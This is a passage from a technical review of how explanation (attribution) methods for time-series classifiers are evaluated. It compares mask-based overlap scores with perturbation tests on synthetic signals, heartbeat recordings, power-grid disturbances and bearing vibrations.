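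Suppose that, for the pump's first map, overwriting steps 4, 7 and 8 in turn lowers the probability of "faulty" from .95 to .70, .45 and .30, while overwriting steps 1, 2 and 9 leaves it at .95, .94 and .93. The differences are .25, .49 and .63, so the degradation score, which is their mean, is .46.

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced the score for images. It added the second direction because networks can react strongly to small changes in meaningless pixels, so a steep fall in probability may only show that a method found such pixels. Starting with the lowest-ranked parts rewards a method whose top-ranked region is enough for the classification on its own. The subtraction also cancels any damage that is the same in both orders. But if the replacement values push every recording towards one class, recordings of that class keep their high probability in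 both orders and score near zero, however good the attribution is.

### The case for a test without a mask

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, argue that perturbation tests are more reliable than other measures because they tie the quality of an explanation to the classification task. They note that measures such as robustness or sparsity cannot show whether a map is better than a random one. A perturbation test can show this without a mask.

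They also used explanations to select channels. One of their datasets tracks people doing shoulder presses, with 50 channels of body-part positions taken from video. They explained a Transformer called ConvTran with SHAP and feature ablation, two methods that had done well in their tests. Feature ablation overwrites one feature at a time and records the change in the output. They then kept the eight channels with the highest average attribution and retrained several classifiers on those alone. A ResNet variant improved from .504 to .771, while ConvTran barely changed (.831 to .828). Eight channels chosen by an expert did about equally well, although the two selections share only three channels.

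The attributions identified useful channels that an expert would not have named. But this doesn't show that the perturbation test picks the best method, because the researchers did not try selecting channels using methods that scored badly. On synthetic data, where two channels held no information, every method except Kernel SHAP ranked those two last.

The same study compares the test with a mask. It reuses the two-wave dataset that Turbé and colleagues built in 2023, with two uninformative channels added. At first the test did not separate the methods. Overwriting readings with standard normal noise made all four classifiers give the same output for every recording, and on ConvTran every method scored between .439 and .463, compared with .444 for random attributions. Turbé and colleagues had trained their networks on damaged series to prevent this. Serramazza and colleagues skipped that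 step because it would rule out classifiers that are already trained. Instead, they tried six kinds of replacement values and kept those that gave a margin of at least 15% over random attributions.

With zeros and averages as replacements, the perturbation test agreed better with the mask, except on dCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM for data with several channels. dCAM had an area under the precision-recall curve of .396, compared with .154 for feature ablation and .052 for random scores. But removing the highest-scored readings caused a drop of .393 for dCAM, almost the same as for random scores (.391), and .667 for feature ablation. A combined score that also counts the lowest-ranked readings put dCAM first, at .273 to .259, so the verdict on dCAM depended on whether the test included those readings.

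The overlap score and the perturbation test agreed much more closely when the methods scored whole stretches of a channel instead of 4,000 separate readings. The researchers compared four methods that alter the input. On two classifiers, both measures ranked the four methods in the same order, and on the other two, the rankings differed only in the order of the top two methods. This is good evidence that the perturbation test can replace a mask of the known fault locations when the aim is to rank similar methods by their average over a dataset.

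### Eight datasets, one difference at a time

Baer and colleagues asked whether the two scores also agree within a dataset, from one class to the other. Each of their recordings has 150 time steps of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. One feature, at a random position, has one of four shapes:

| Feature | Shape inside its window |
|---|---|
| Level shift | constant height $A$ |
| Pulse | smooth bump that peaks at $A$ |
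| Sine | oscillation of amplitude $A$ that repeats every 10 steps |
| Trend | straight rise from 0 to $A$ |

In each dataset, both classes contain the same shape. In the amplitude contrast, the shape has $A$ = 1 in class 0 and $A$ = 2 in class 1, and lasts 60 steps in both. In the length contrast, it lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1, with $A$ = 2 in both. Four shapes and two contrasts make eight datasets, each with 1,000 training, 300 validation and 300 test recordings.

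The researchers trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime, two convolutional networks widely used for time series. Both reached an accuracy of at least .90 on every dataset, except for InceptionTime on the amplitude-contrast pulse (.723). The researchers explained each prediction with the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion. The mask-based score was AUC-PR′, the chance-corrected area under the precision-recall curve, with a chance level of .20 or .40 here. For the degradation score, they used either zeros or Gaussian noise to overwrite as many time steps as the feature is long.

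Averaged over networks and methods, AUC-PR′ was higher for class 1, which has the stronger or longer feature, on seven of the eight datasets. The degradation score was higher for class 0 on six of the eight. The two scores were higher for opposite classes on five datasets and for the same class on both level-shift datasets and the length-contrast pulse. Rank correlations between the two scores, calculated for each recording and averaged by dataset and class, ranged from −.18 for class 0 of the amplitude-contrast sine to .291 for class 1 of the length-contrast sine.

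The averages don't show how much the networks differ. On the six datasets with a pulse, sine or trend, the ResNet's degradation scores were always higher for class 0, but InceptionTime's were higher for class 1 on four of the six. The amplitude-contrast trend is a clear example. The table gives the scores for integrated gradients, with zeros as the replacement values.

| Network | AUC-PR′, class 0 | AUC-PR′, class 1 | Degradation score, class 0 | Degradation score, class 1 |
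|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | .074 | .278 | .446 | .051 |
| InceptionTime | .451 | .588 | −.011 | .718 |

InceptionTime behaves as one might expect. Erasing part of a strong trend makes it look like a weak one, so confidence in class 1 drops sharply. Erasing part of a weak trend makes it weaker, and the network still assigns it to class 0. The attribution for class 0 therefore scores near zero in the test even though it matches the mask fairly well. The ResNet's figures would make sense if it tended to assign partly erased recordings to class 1. Baer and colleagues did not test either explanation, but the quality of the attributions alone does not easily explain the reversal between networks, because the mask-based score is higher for class 1 on both.

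### A level shift that both networks classify perfectly

In the length-contrast level shift, every recording contains a raised stretch, which lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. Both networks reached an accuracy of 1.000. These are the scores for class 1:

| Network and method | AUC-PR′ | Degradation score, noise | Degradation score, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, gradient | .483 | −.142 | −.140 |
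| ResNet, integrated gradients | −.101 | −.071 | .081 |
| ResNet, occlusion | −.038 | .032 | .171 |
| InceptionTime, gradient | −.002 | −.058 | −.116 |
| InceptionTime, integrated gradients | −.101 | −.078 | .038 |
| InceptionTime, occlusion | −.183 | −.060 | .164 |

Only the gradient on the ResNet matches the mask clearly better than chance, and it fails both perturbation tests. Occlusion on InceptionTime matches the mask worst. Its chance-corrected score of −.183 corresponds to an uncorrected area of .29, compared with about .40 for random scores. It passes the perturbation test that uses zeros but fails the one that uses noise.

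Baer and colleagues suggest that the attributions mark the points where the level changes rather than the whole raised stretch. A network could distinguish the classes by the distance between the rise and the fall, without using the readings in between. A faithful attribution would then mark a few steps around each edge, and about half of those lie outside the mask. If it marked five steps on each side of both edges and gave all remaining steps zero, its stepwise average precision would be .42 and its corrected score only .03. The perturbation test would also give a low score, because overwriting single steps does little to hide an edge.

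This is an interpretation, since the study did not check which readings the networks use. It also explains scores near zero better than scores well below it, because a negative score requires background steps to outrank the raised stretch. If the ten steps just outside the edges ranked first and all the others were in random order, the corrected score would be about −.09, close to the −.101 for integrated gradients. To reach −.183 in this way, about 35 of the 90 background steps would have to rank first, which is more than the number immediately around two edges.

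Standardisation can leak class information into the background, which may explain why so much attribution could fall there. Baer and colleagues standardised the recordings before training, apparently each one separately, which would leave the background at about −.57 in class 1 and −.31 in class 0. Averaged over 90 steps, that difference is more than three standard errors, which is enough for a network to use.

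By the same calculation, neither zeros nor noise are neutral replacement values. The raised stretch in class 1 sits at about .86 after standardisation, so a zero lies between that level and the background. The replacement noise has a standard deviation of 1, compared with about .71 for the standardised background.

Baer and colleagues acknowledge that Turbé and colleagues' objection to masks also applies to their own score, because a network may legitimately use only the change points or pick up unintended patterns. They also tested only two networks and three general-purpose methods, on single-sensor signals with one compact feature. In the later paper on the xaitimesynth package, Baer presents mask-based scores as a complement to perturbation tests.

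### When one class supplies the whole score

The June study followed up an earlier result on real data by Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025). *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* reports degradation scores on four public datasets, including engine noise (FordA and FordB) and sensor readings from semiconductor production (Wafer). With InceptionTime and occlusion on FordB, class 1 recordings responded to the perturbation, while scores for class 0 recordings stayed near zero for every replacement value tested.

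To make such gaps visible, they subtract a penalty for the difference between the classes. With two classes and the penalty at full strength,

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\right|$$

When both classes contribute the same number of recordings, as they did here, the formula gives the score of the worse class. For occlusion on FordA, with InceptionTime and zeros, the score falls from .205 to −.001. The two class averages must therefore have been about .411 and −.001, so one class supplied nearly all of a score that had looked respectable. For datasets with more classes, the formula averages the differences over all pairs, which can hide a problem in one pair.

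Baer and colleagues suspect that a network learns to associate certain values with a class. If it associates a flat stretch at zero with class 0, replacing readings with zeros cannot reduce its confidence in that class. To check this, they replaced readings with constants from −2 to 2. On FordA and FordB, 0.5 often gave the best class-adjusted scores, while most negative constants gave negative scores. On Wafer, the best constant varied with the attribution method. They recommend reporting results by class and testing each recording with several replacement values that push the prediction in different directions. They caution that the patterns may be specific to their four datasets and two networks.

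Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) had already warned in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* that a zero can signal an anomaly in sensor data. They overwrote the top-scored time points in ten datasets and, as a control, the same number of random points. When they used inverted values as replacements, overwriting random points reduced a small convolutional network's accuracy by .45, and overwriting the points chosen by the best attribution method reduced it by .46. With local averages, the reductions were .10 and .41. The masks in the June study show that such class differences don't come from the perturbation test alone, because AUC-PR′ also differed between classes, though usually in the other direction.

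### Tests that damage data the way the explanation did

Occlusion and feature ablation calculate their scores by overwriting parts of the input, and a perturbation test grades those scores in much the same way. This may be why occlusion did well on the level shift when the test replaced readings with zeros, despite missing the mask. Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) compared twelve methods on six datasets in *Time to Focus*, and their results fit this explanation. They set whole recordings to zero and restored readings in order of attribution until the network again gave its original answer for 90% of the recordings. On FordA, occlusion needed 43% of the readings, feature ablation 44%, integrated gradients 70% and the plain gradient 88%. Gradient-based methods did slightly better on a different measure, which compares the scores with the effects of random changes.

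Guided backpropagation does not fit this pattern. It needed only 33% of the readings on FordA, the smallest share of any method, although its image maps hardly change when a network's weights are randomized. A good result in this test may therefore be weak evidence that a method describes a particular network.

The choice of replacement values can also change which method scores highest. On the exercise data, Serramazza and colleagues tested ConvTran with three kinds of random noise, and a different method came first each time. SHAP scored highest with standard normal noise (.871, against .776 for feature ablation), feature permutation with noise matched to each time point, and feature ablation with noise matched to the whole dataset. Serramazza and colleagues average over several kinds of replacement but regard the choice as an open problem. Researchers who study machine sounds face the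 same problem when they remove frequency bands instead of time steps, because they too have to decide what should remain.

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, call the underlying problem "teaching-to-the-test". Their method, GRAIL, scores whole regions of a signal, such as one wave of a heartbeat. It estimates what a region contributes by replacing it with a plausible alternative that a statistical model generates to fit the surrounding signal. The researchers graded GRAIL and twelve other methods with two tests. One replaces regions with generated alternatives, as GRAIL does, and the other splices in simpler substitutes, which is closer to how most of the other methods work. Each test's score is the rank correlation between the regions' attributions and the network's responses to losing those regions.

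| Data and method | Generated replacement | Spliced replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, GRAIL | .872 | −.184 |
| Synthetic, integrated gradients | −.288 | .568 |
| Heartbeats, GRAIL | .828 | .374 |
| Heartbeats, integrated gradients | .518 | .426 |
| Heartbeats, Kernel SHAP | .662 | .478 |

On the synthetic signals, the method that wins each test fails the other. The heartbeat results are less extreme, since every method has a positive score in both tests. Menadjiev and colleagues write that GRAIL still wins on real data with the other methods' kind of replacement, but their figures do not support this, since eight of the twelve other methods score higher than GRAIL in the splicing test on heartbeats. GRAIL's lead in the first test is open to the same objection they raise against its competitors, which is why they report both tests.

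### Heartbeats with annotated waves

Electrocardiograms are among the few real signals in which experts have marked individual events. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used eight-second recordings in which every beat has a label. The network had to detect premature beats, and the mask covers each premature beat in full. The evaluation included only recordings that the network classified correctly with more than 90% confidence, so a poor score is less likely to be due to the classifier.

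| Method | Top-L IoU | Highest score in the mask | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .109 | .186 | .004 |
| Integrated gradients | .224 | .684 | .885 |
| DeepSHAP | .213 | .556 | .883 |
| Grad-CAM | .485 | .705 | .888 |

The three methods are practically tied in the perturbation test, but Grad-CAM's overlap score (IoU) is more than twice as high as the other two. These scores imply that about 65% of Grad-CAM's top points fall inside the premature beats, compared with about 37% for integrated gradients. The mask may explain much of the gap. It extends from the premature beat to the midpoints between it and the neighboring beats, which includes flat stretches that a network may not need, and Grad-CAM's coarse maps easily fill such a span. Integrated gradients come close to Grad-CAM when judged by the position of the highest score, so a cardiologist who only needs to know which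 beat to look at would find little difference between them.

The GRAIL study uses finer annotations. Cardiologists marked the P wave, the QRS complex (the sharp spike when the main chambers contract) and the T wave in each beat, and the mask covers the wave that should distinguish the condition. In one comparison, GRAIL's default version had a lower area under the precision-recall curve (.480) than TimeSHAP, a SHAP variant for sequences (.554). GRAIL did better in the perturbation test with generated replacements, scoring .831 to TimeSHAP's .624. The two methods ran on different numbers of beats, so the comparison is approximate.

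Another experiment in the paper changes the overlap score without changing the perturbation score. GRAIL first calculates the total credit for each wave and then spreads it over the wave's time steps. Spreading it evenly gave an area of .688 against the annotations, while spreading it according to the effect of occluding single steps gave .406. The totals are the same in both cases, so the .28 difference in the overlap score came entirely from how the credit was spread within each wave. The perturbation score cannot change because it uses only the totals.

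Premature beats from the lower chambers are identified by an abnormal QRS complex. For these beats, the QRS complex had the largest total in 31 of 40 recordings. This shows only that the explanations are plausible, though the paper takes it as proof that they are faithful. The next example, from a second heartbeat database, shows why the distinction matters.

In one test, the network had to detect a thickened left ventricle, which cardiologists recognise mainly from the voltage of the QRS complex. It also received each patient's age and sex. When Menadjiev and colleagues ranked these two inputs together with the waves, age came first in 62.5% of 40 recordings, and the share in which the expected wave came first fell from 57.5% to 32.5%. The perturbation score barely changed, from .598 to .597. In a separate check, they replaced only the age with a typical value, and the network's log-odds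 shifted by 1.149 on average. The network therefore does rely on age, which annotations of the waves cannot mark.

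## Power-grid disturbances with computed start and end points

A power grid supplies voltage as a nearly perfect sine wave of 50 or 60 cycles per second. Engineers name disturbances of this wave by their shape, and standard equations describe the common ones. A program can therefore generate a disturbed recording and calculate exactly which samples the disturbance affects, without the expert annotations that the heartbeat studies needed.

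### From an equation to a mask

The table describes nine disturbances as researchers simulate them. Most of the ranges come from *A Research Review on Detection and Classification of Power Quality Disturbances* (2020), and the harmonics from *Classification of power quality disturbances in microgrids*.

| Disturbance | What happens to the voltage | Extent in a ten-cycle recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sag | It drops by 10% to 90%. | one to nine cycles |
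| Interruption | It drops by more than 90%. | one to nine cycles |
| Swell | It rises by 10% to 80%. | one to nine cycles |
| Oscillatory transient | A burst of oscillation at 300 to 900 Hz dies away. | half a cycle to three cycles |
| Impulsive transient | A single surge appears and vanishes. | a small part of one cycle |
| Notch | A brief dip recurs in every cycle. | a small part of every cycle |
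| Spike | A brief rise recurs in every cycle. | a small part of every cycle |
| Flicker | The height of the wave fluctuates 5 to 20 times per second. | the whole recording |
| Harmonics | Waves at three, five and seven times the grid frequency distort its shape. | the whole recording |

Some of these disturbances only roughly resemble real ones. According to *EGFC* (2020), a paper on another kind of disturbance classifier, a real spike usually lasts 1 to 30 microseconds. The experiments below use 3,200 samples per second, so neighbouring samples are about 312 microseconds apart and most real spikes would fall between them.

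For a sag that starts at $t_1$ and ends at $t_2$, the equation is

$$x(t) = \big[1 - \alpha\,\big(u(t - t_1) - u(t - t_2)\big)\big]\sin(\omega t)$$

The step function $u$ is 0 before its argument reaches zero and 1 afterwards, so the wave shrinks by the fraction $\alpha$ between $t_1$ and $t_2$ and is normal elsewhere. Subtracting the normal wave leaves the disturbance on its own:

$$d(t) = -\alpha \sin(\omega t) \ \text{ for } t_1 \le t < t_2, \qquad d(t) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

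The mask contains every sample where $|d|$ exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$. A sine wave crosses zero twice per cycle, so the mask of a sag can have tiny gaps. With $\alpha$ = .5 and a threshold of .01 (1% of the normal peak), the gaps make up about 1.3% of the sag. The same threshold would remove nearly a fifth of a flicker with an amplitude of .1, because flicker also fades to zero each time the fluctuation changes sign.

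### Accurate networks, poor maps

Chen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on simulated recordings of 640 samples (ten cycles of 64 samples). The 15 disturbance classes include six combinations, such as a sag with harmonics. The researchers tested on 7,500 disturbed waveforms in five sets. They compared the single network with an ensemble of five that differ only in their random seeds, and they compared occlusion with LIME and Grad-CAM.

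The single network classified 97.7% of the waveforms correctly, but its occlusion maps had a mean top-L IoU of only .257 on the seven classes whose disturbance covers only part of the recording. The ensemble classified 98.1% correctly, and its averaged maps had an IoU of .299.

*A Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explanations in Power Quality Disturbance Classification* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026), a companion study, used the same 15 types of disturbance and a larger network, with about 164,000 parameters instead of roughly 3,700. This network classified 99.4% of 3,000 test waveforms correctly. The table shows the IoU by class, with the larger network in the last column.

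| Disturbance | Occlusion, one small network | Occlusion, five small networks | Grad-CAM, five small networks | Occlusion, one larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive transient | .005 | .104 | .101 | .235 |
| Notch | .010 | .020 | .060 | .035 |
| Spike | .106 | .123 | .055 | .008 |
| Interruption | .112 | .105 | .246 | .152 |
| Sag | .291 | .364 | .273 | .299 |
| Swell | .618 | .773 | .308 | .748 |
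| Oscillatory transient | .654 | .601 | .329 | .703 |

The small network's design may account for part of this spread. Each filter in its last convolutional layer covers only 11 samples at a time, about a sixth of a cycle, and the next layer keeps only the strongest response of each of the 16 filters. The decision for any recording therefore depends on at most 16 stretches of 11 samples, or 176 samples in total. A five-cycle sag lasts 320 samples, so a faithful attribution map of this network could not cover the whole mask of such a sag.

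The location of those strongest responses probably matters too. Filters tend to respond more strongly to larger waves, and the largest waves are inside the disturbance during a swell but outside it during a sag or an interruption. This would explain why swells score so much higher than sags even though their equations differ only in a sign. Neither study tests this explanation, and a network can also learn filters that respond most to a weak signal.

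### What a random map would score

An IoU of .291 means little without the chance level. Suppose that the event covers a share $p$ of a recording with $N$ samples, so that its length is $L = pN$. If a random map selects $L$ samples, each has probability $p$ of lying in the mask, and the expected overlap is $pL$. The union is then about $2L - pL$, which gives

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{pL}{2L - pL} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

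*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* proves a more general result for two independent random sets, which reduces to this formula when both sets cover the same share. The formula is slightly off in very short series. For example, it gives .18 for the pump's three-step fault, while the exact average is .20.

The chance level is .1/1.9 = .053 for an event that covers a tenth of the recording and .99/1.01 = .980 for one that covers 99% of it. A score of .5 would be excellent for the first event but impossible for the second, because two selections that each cover 99% of a recording must overlap almost completely. In general, if an event covers a fraction $p$ of the recording and $p$ is greater than one half, no map can score below $2p - 1$.

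This applies to eight of the 15 classes: flicker, harmonics, and the six combinations that include one or the other. Their IoU was .997 or .998 for the small networks with every attribution method, and .997 to .999 for the larger network with occlusion. A mask with 639 of the 640 samples would produce almost exactly these values. Unless a map ranks the one unmasked sample last, it overlaps the mask on 638 samples out of a union of 640, which gives an IoU of .997. The unmasked sample could well be the first one, if the sine wave starts at zero.

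These eight classes, where the map makes no difference, also raise the overall average. They contribute .532 of the single small network's mean IoU of .651 across all 15 classes. Chen and colleagues therefore report the other seven separately.

The chance level still varies widely among those seven. An oscillatory transient covers at most three of the ten cycles, so random maps would score no more than about .18, and the single network's .654 is well above chance. An impulsive transient lasts about six samples, which gives a chance level of .005, and the single network also scored .005.

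For sags, swells and interruptions, the chance level depends on how the simulation sets their lengths. If every length from one to nine cycles is equally likely, random maps average .37. If it instead draws a random start and then a random end, short events are more common and the average is about .21. Maps for swells score far above both values. The single network's sag maps score .291, which is between the two. Its interruption maps score .112, well below both, so they tend to point away from the interruption.

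Chen, Yu and Muttaqi suggest a reason for this last result. Their occlusion overwrites the signal with zeros, and during an interruption the voltage is already close to zero. Covering the fault therefore barely changes the signal, while covering a healthy cycle changes it a lot. Grad-CAM, which overwrites nothing, scored .246 on interruptions, the best of the three attribution methods. The choice of replacement value also causes problems in the perturbation tests, but here it distorts the explanation itself.

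### How much the occlusion window explains

Chen and colleagues link the low scores for impulsive transients and notches to their 60-sample occlusion window, which covers nearly a full cycle. This explanation fits notches better than impulses.

A notch recurs every 64 samples, so a 60-sample window almost always covers at least part of one and always leaves about nine others untouched. The network's output should therefore change by a similar amount at every window position, giving the notches about the same relevance in the map as the normal voltage between them. Spikes have the same problem. In the companion study, which used a 64-sample window, the relevance mass accuracy (RMA) for spikes was .031 for the plain map and for all five ways of summarising maps from many versions of the network. This constant value would be expected if the attribution were spread evenly over each cycle.

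A single impulse is different. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi give each sample the average score of all windows that contain it. Suppose that an impulse is one sample long and that the output changes only when a window covers it, by the same amount each time. With a 60-sample window that moves one sample at a time, a sample at distance $k$ from the impulse then gets a score proportional to

$$\frac{60 - k}{60} \quad \text{for } k < 60$$

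The attribution scores form a triangle that peaks exactly at the impulse. The highest-scored sample is therefore the correct one and the IoU is 1, but only a sixtieth of the attribution lies inside the mask, so the RMA is .017. A wide window thus limits the RMA of a short event without necessarily limiting its IoU.

The companion study's figures partly fit this explanation. For impulsive transients, the larger network had an RMA of only .010 but an IoU of .235, even though the window was slightly wider and moved eight samples at a time, so the small network's .005 must have some further cause. Blanking out almost a full cycle may itself create a short interruption. If that lowers the probability of "impulsive transient" wherever the window lands, the side effects hide the tip of the triangle. Repeating the test with an eight-sample window, or with normal voltage as the replacement, would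 show which of these causes matters more.

### LIME leads on one score, occlusion on the other

Occlusion already had a good reputation in this field. In *Measuring explainability and trustworthiness of power quality disturbances classifiers using XAI*, Machlev, Perl and colleagues (2022) defined what counts as a correct explanation of a voltage disturbance and scored combinations of classifiers and attribution methods against that definition. For each disturbance, they chose the combination that scored best on validation data and used it on the test data. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi cite this work as evidence that occlusion can explain such classifiers better than the alternatives. The procedure suits its purpose of winning power engineers' trust, but it selects maps for plausibility rather than faithfulness to the classifier.

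Later, in *Explaining the decisions of power quality disturbance classifiers using latent space features*, Machlev, Perl and colleagues instead calculated the importance of features in a compressed version of the signal and then mapped the result back to the waveform.

The 2026 comparison shows that the best method also depends on the score. These are the means over the seven partial-recording classes, with maps averaged over the five small networks:

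| Method | RMA | Top-L IoU |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | .409 | .225 |
| Grad-CAM | .398 | .196 |
| Occlusion | .147 | .300 |

The order of LIME and occlusion reverses for the same reason as with the two pump maps in the opening section. LIME's linear model is sparse here, so most pieces of the signal score zero. If the few nonzero pieces lie inside the disturbance, the RMA is high, but the rest of the top-L selection is arbitrary. Occlusion gives almost every sample some score, so much of its attribution falls outside the mask, but its ranking is still informative among lower-scoring samples.

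LIME's sparsity can also distort the comparison. In the companion study, 86 of 150 LIME maps were zero everywhere. Such a map has no RMA, so Chen, Yu and Muttaqi scored only the other 64. LIME's RMA on these was .816, against .639 for occlusion on all 150 recordings. But occlusion scored .770 on the same 64 recordings, so most of LIME's apparent lead came from excluding the other 86, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

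The companion study also ran a perturbation test that overwrote blocks of 64 samples with zeros. The area under the probability curve (lower is better) was .309 for occlusion and .423 for Kernel SHAP. Occlusion also computes its scores by zeroing blocks of 64 samples, so the test favored it, as such tests usually favor perturbation methods. On the 64 usable recordings, LIME and occlusion were practically equal.

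### Averaging the maps of several networks

Networks with equal accuracy can give different explanations of the same recording. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi compare three versions of one network, with slightly different weights, on a recording that combines a flicker with a sag. All three classify it correctly, but one explanation map highlights the sag, another the flicker, and the third both, though the sag only weakly. Each map could be faithful to its own network. An engineer who saw only one of them would not learn that an equally accurate network could classify the recording from the other part of the disturbance.

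Chen and colleagues therefore explain each of the five networks separately and average the maps. Averaging raised the mean IoU over the seven classes by .042 (95% confidence interval .035 to .049), with an increase in all five test sets. More than half of the gain came from swells. IoU also rose for impulsive transients and sags, rose slightly for notches and spikes, and fell for interruptions and oscillatory transients. The RMA fell from .173 to .147.

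The larger networks showed no such gain. Across all 15 classes, the averaged map of five networks had an IoU of .6758, compared with .6775 for one network. Perhaps a small network relies on so few places in the signal that combining the maps of five covers more of the disturbance. In that case, the average would be more plausible, because it matches the mask better than any single map, but not more faithful, because it doesn't describe any single network.

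Taking the lowest of the five networks' scores for each sample, instead of the mean, leaves a high score only where all five networks give one. On the small networks, this increased the RMA from .147 to .193 but reduced the IoU from .299 to .273. Chen and colleagues explain that the networks' scores match at the core of a disturbance but differ at its edges. Taking the lowest score therefore removes the edges, and the IoU calculation includes samples from elsewhere in their place.

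For interruptions, a map of how much the five scores varied relative to their mean was more informative than the mean itself, with an IoU of .332 compared with .105. The networks disagreed most near the points where the voltage drops out or returns. Chen and colleagues caution that such a map shows disagreement, not relevance. On swells, its IoU was only .115.

### Noise and real sags

Chen and colleagues also added noise to the recordings and recomputed the explanation maps. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, where the noise has 1% of the signal's power, the IoU on the seven classes fell by .104, about a third of its value, and the correlation between the original and recomputed maps was only .112. At 30 decibels, where the noise has a tenth of that power, the IoU still fell by .095.

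Making the wave 5% larger or smaller left the average IoU with the mask about the same or slightly higher. But the samples selected before and after the change had an IoU of only about 0.5 with each other. A stable localisation score therefore does not guarantee a stable explanation, since different samples can match the mask equally well on average.

The companion study shows that an average over all classes can hide how much noise degrades the explanations. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi trained their network on noise-free recordings and then added noise to 750 test waveforms. At 10 decibels, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 15.3%, but the mean RMA fell only from .681 to .615. It was almost the same (.619) when the map explained the class that the network had predicted, which was usually wrong. On five classes with localised disturbances, however, the IoU of the plain occlusion maps fell from .444 to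 .160.

Both studies also applied their networks to real recordings from the power network of the University of Cádiz, resampled to match the simulated data. These recordings have no mask because nobody knows what the undisturbed wave would have been. Chen and colleagues selected two windows with clear sags, and the ensemble classified both correctly. In the first, its confidence was fairly high and the attribution clustered near the visible sag. In the second, it also assigned some probability to an oscillatory transient, and the maps highlighted a small deformation near the point where the waveform changes. That deformation could be part of the sag's onset or a separate event, and without a mask the researchers could only judge by eye which it was.

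Chen, Yu and Muttaqi likewise found the strongest attribution inside the sag in two recordings, with each of two networks. They also cut 26 recordings into 104 windows without choosing them by hand. The network's uncertainty about the class separated these windows from the simulated ones with an area under the ROC curve of .989, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The real recordings evidently differ from the simulated ones in ways that affect the classifier, so its localisation scores on simulated sags may not carry over to real ones.

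## Vibration in rotating machines: faults known by their frequency

Recordings of a damaged bearing, like those of real voltage sags, have no mask over time. For bearings, however, two short formulas from physics are enough to calculate a mask over frequencies.

### How often a damaged bearing knocks

In a ball bearing, the inner ring turns with the shaft, the outer ring usually stays still, and the balls roll between them. If the outer ring has a small pit, each ball causes a knock as it rolls over the pit, so the frequency of the knocks is the rate at which balls pass it.

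A ball that rolls between a moving surface and a fixed one travels at half the speed of the moving surface, so the balls circle the shaft at a little under half its rotation rate. A pit in the inner ring turns with the shaft and meets the balls at the difference between the two rates. With $n$ balls of diameter $d$ and $f_r$ shaft rotations per second, the knocks per second are

$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right), \qquad f_{\text{inner}} = \frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

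$D$ is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and $\alpha$ is the angle at which the balls press against the rings. The two rates add up to $n f_r$, which is useful for checking published values.

Many studies use recordings from Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center*, where researchers used electric sparks to make pits of 0.007 to 0.040 inches in bearings and ran them in a test motor. The bearing at the drive end, an SKF 6205, has nine balls, a ratio $d/D$ of about .2033 and a contact angle of zero. At 1,800 revolutions per minute, $f_r$ is 30, so

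$$f_{\text{outer}} = 135 \times .7967 = 107.55 \text{ Hz}, \qquad f_{\text{inner}} = 135 \times 1.2033 = 162.45 \text{ Hz}$$

### Two frequencies in one signal

Each knock makes the surrounding metal ring, often at a few thousand hertz. The frequency of this ringing, called the carrier frequency, depends on the structure. The rate of the knocks, called the modulation frequency, depends on which part is damaged.

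A map that scores each raw time step does not show frequencies directly, because a frequency describes a pattern across many steps. At 12,000 samples per second, knocks from the outer ring are about 112 samples apart and knocks from the inner ring about 74. Even if a map marked every knock, so that an engineer could measure the gaps, the scores would not show whether the network used the gaps, the pitch of the ringing or just its loudness. In practice, noise also often hides the knocks.

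An ordinary spectrum shows the carrier clearly, but it shows the modulation only as small side peaks, which noise can cover. Engineers therefore compute the signal's envelope, a curve that follows the height of the ringing, and then the spectrum of that curve. The envelope spectrum discards the carrier, and a pit in the outer ring should produce peaks in it at 107.55 Hz and its multiples.

### Clipped sine waves and an unbalanced motor

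In *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, Mey and Neufeld (2022) tested explanations of networks that take spectra as their input. They generated a sine wave of rising frequency, like the vibration of a machine speeding up, and added two higher tones of constant frequency. In one of the two classes, they clipped the rising wave at −0.7 and 0.7. Clipping adds energy at multiples of the wave's frequency, so a good explanation should mark those multiples and not the two constant tones, which are the same in both classes.

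The networks classified every test example correctly. The researchers then judged three attribution methods by eye:

- Grad-CAM marked the multiples in the clipped class and ignored the constant tones. In the unclipped class, it marked parts of the spectrum that seem to contain nothing relevant.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, and each layer divides it among its inputs according to their contributions. It marked the multiples but also the constant tones.
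- An adapted LIME swapped whole frequency bands between the classes and produced one map for the entire dataset. It marked the band just above the rising wave and left out the constant tones, but its maps were coarse and could not explain a single recording.

No method met every condition. The known answer is also slightly ambiguous, because clipping changes the rising wave as well as adding new frequencies. Clipping a wave of height 1 at 0.7 lowers the strength of its basic frequency by about 19%, and the strongest new multiple of that frequency is smaller than that loss. A network could therefore separate the classes using the basic frequency alone, and a map that marked only that frequency would then be faithful.

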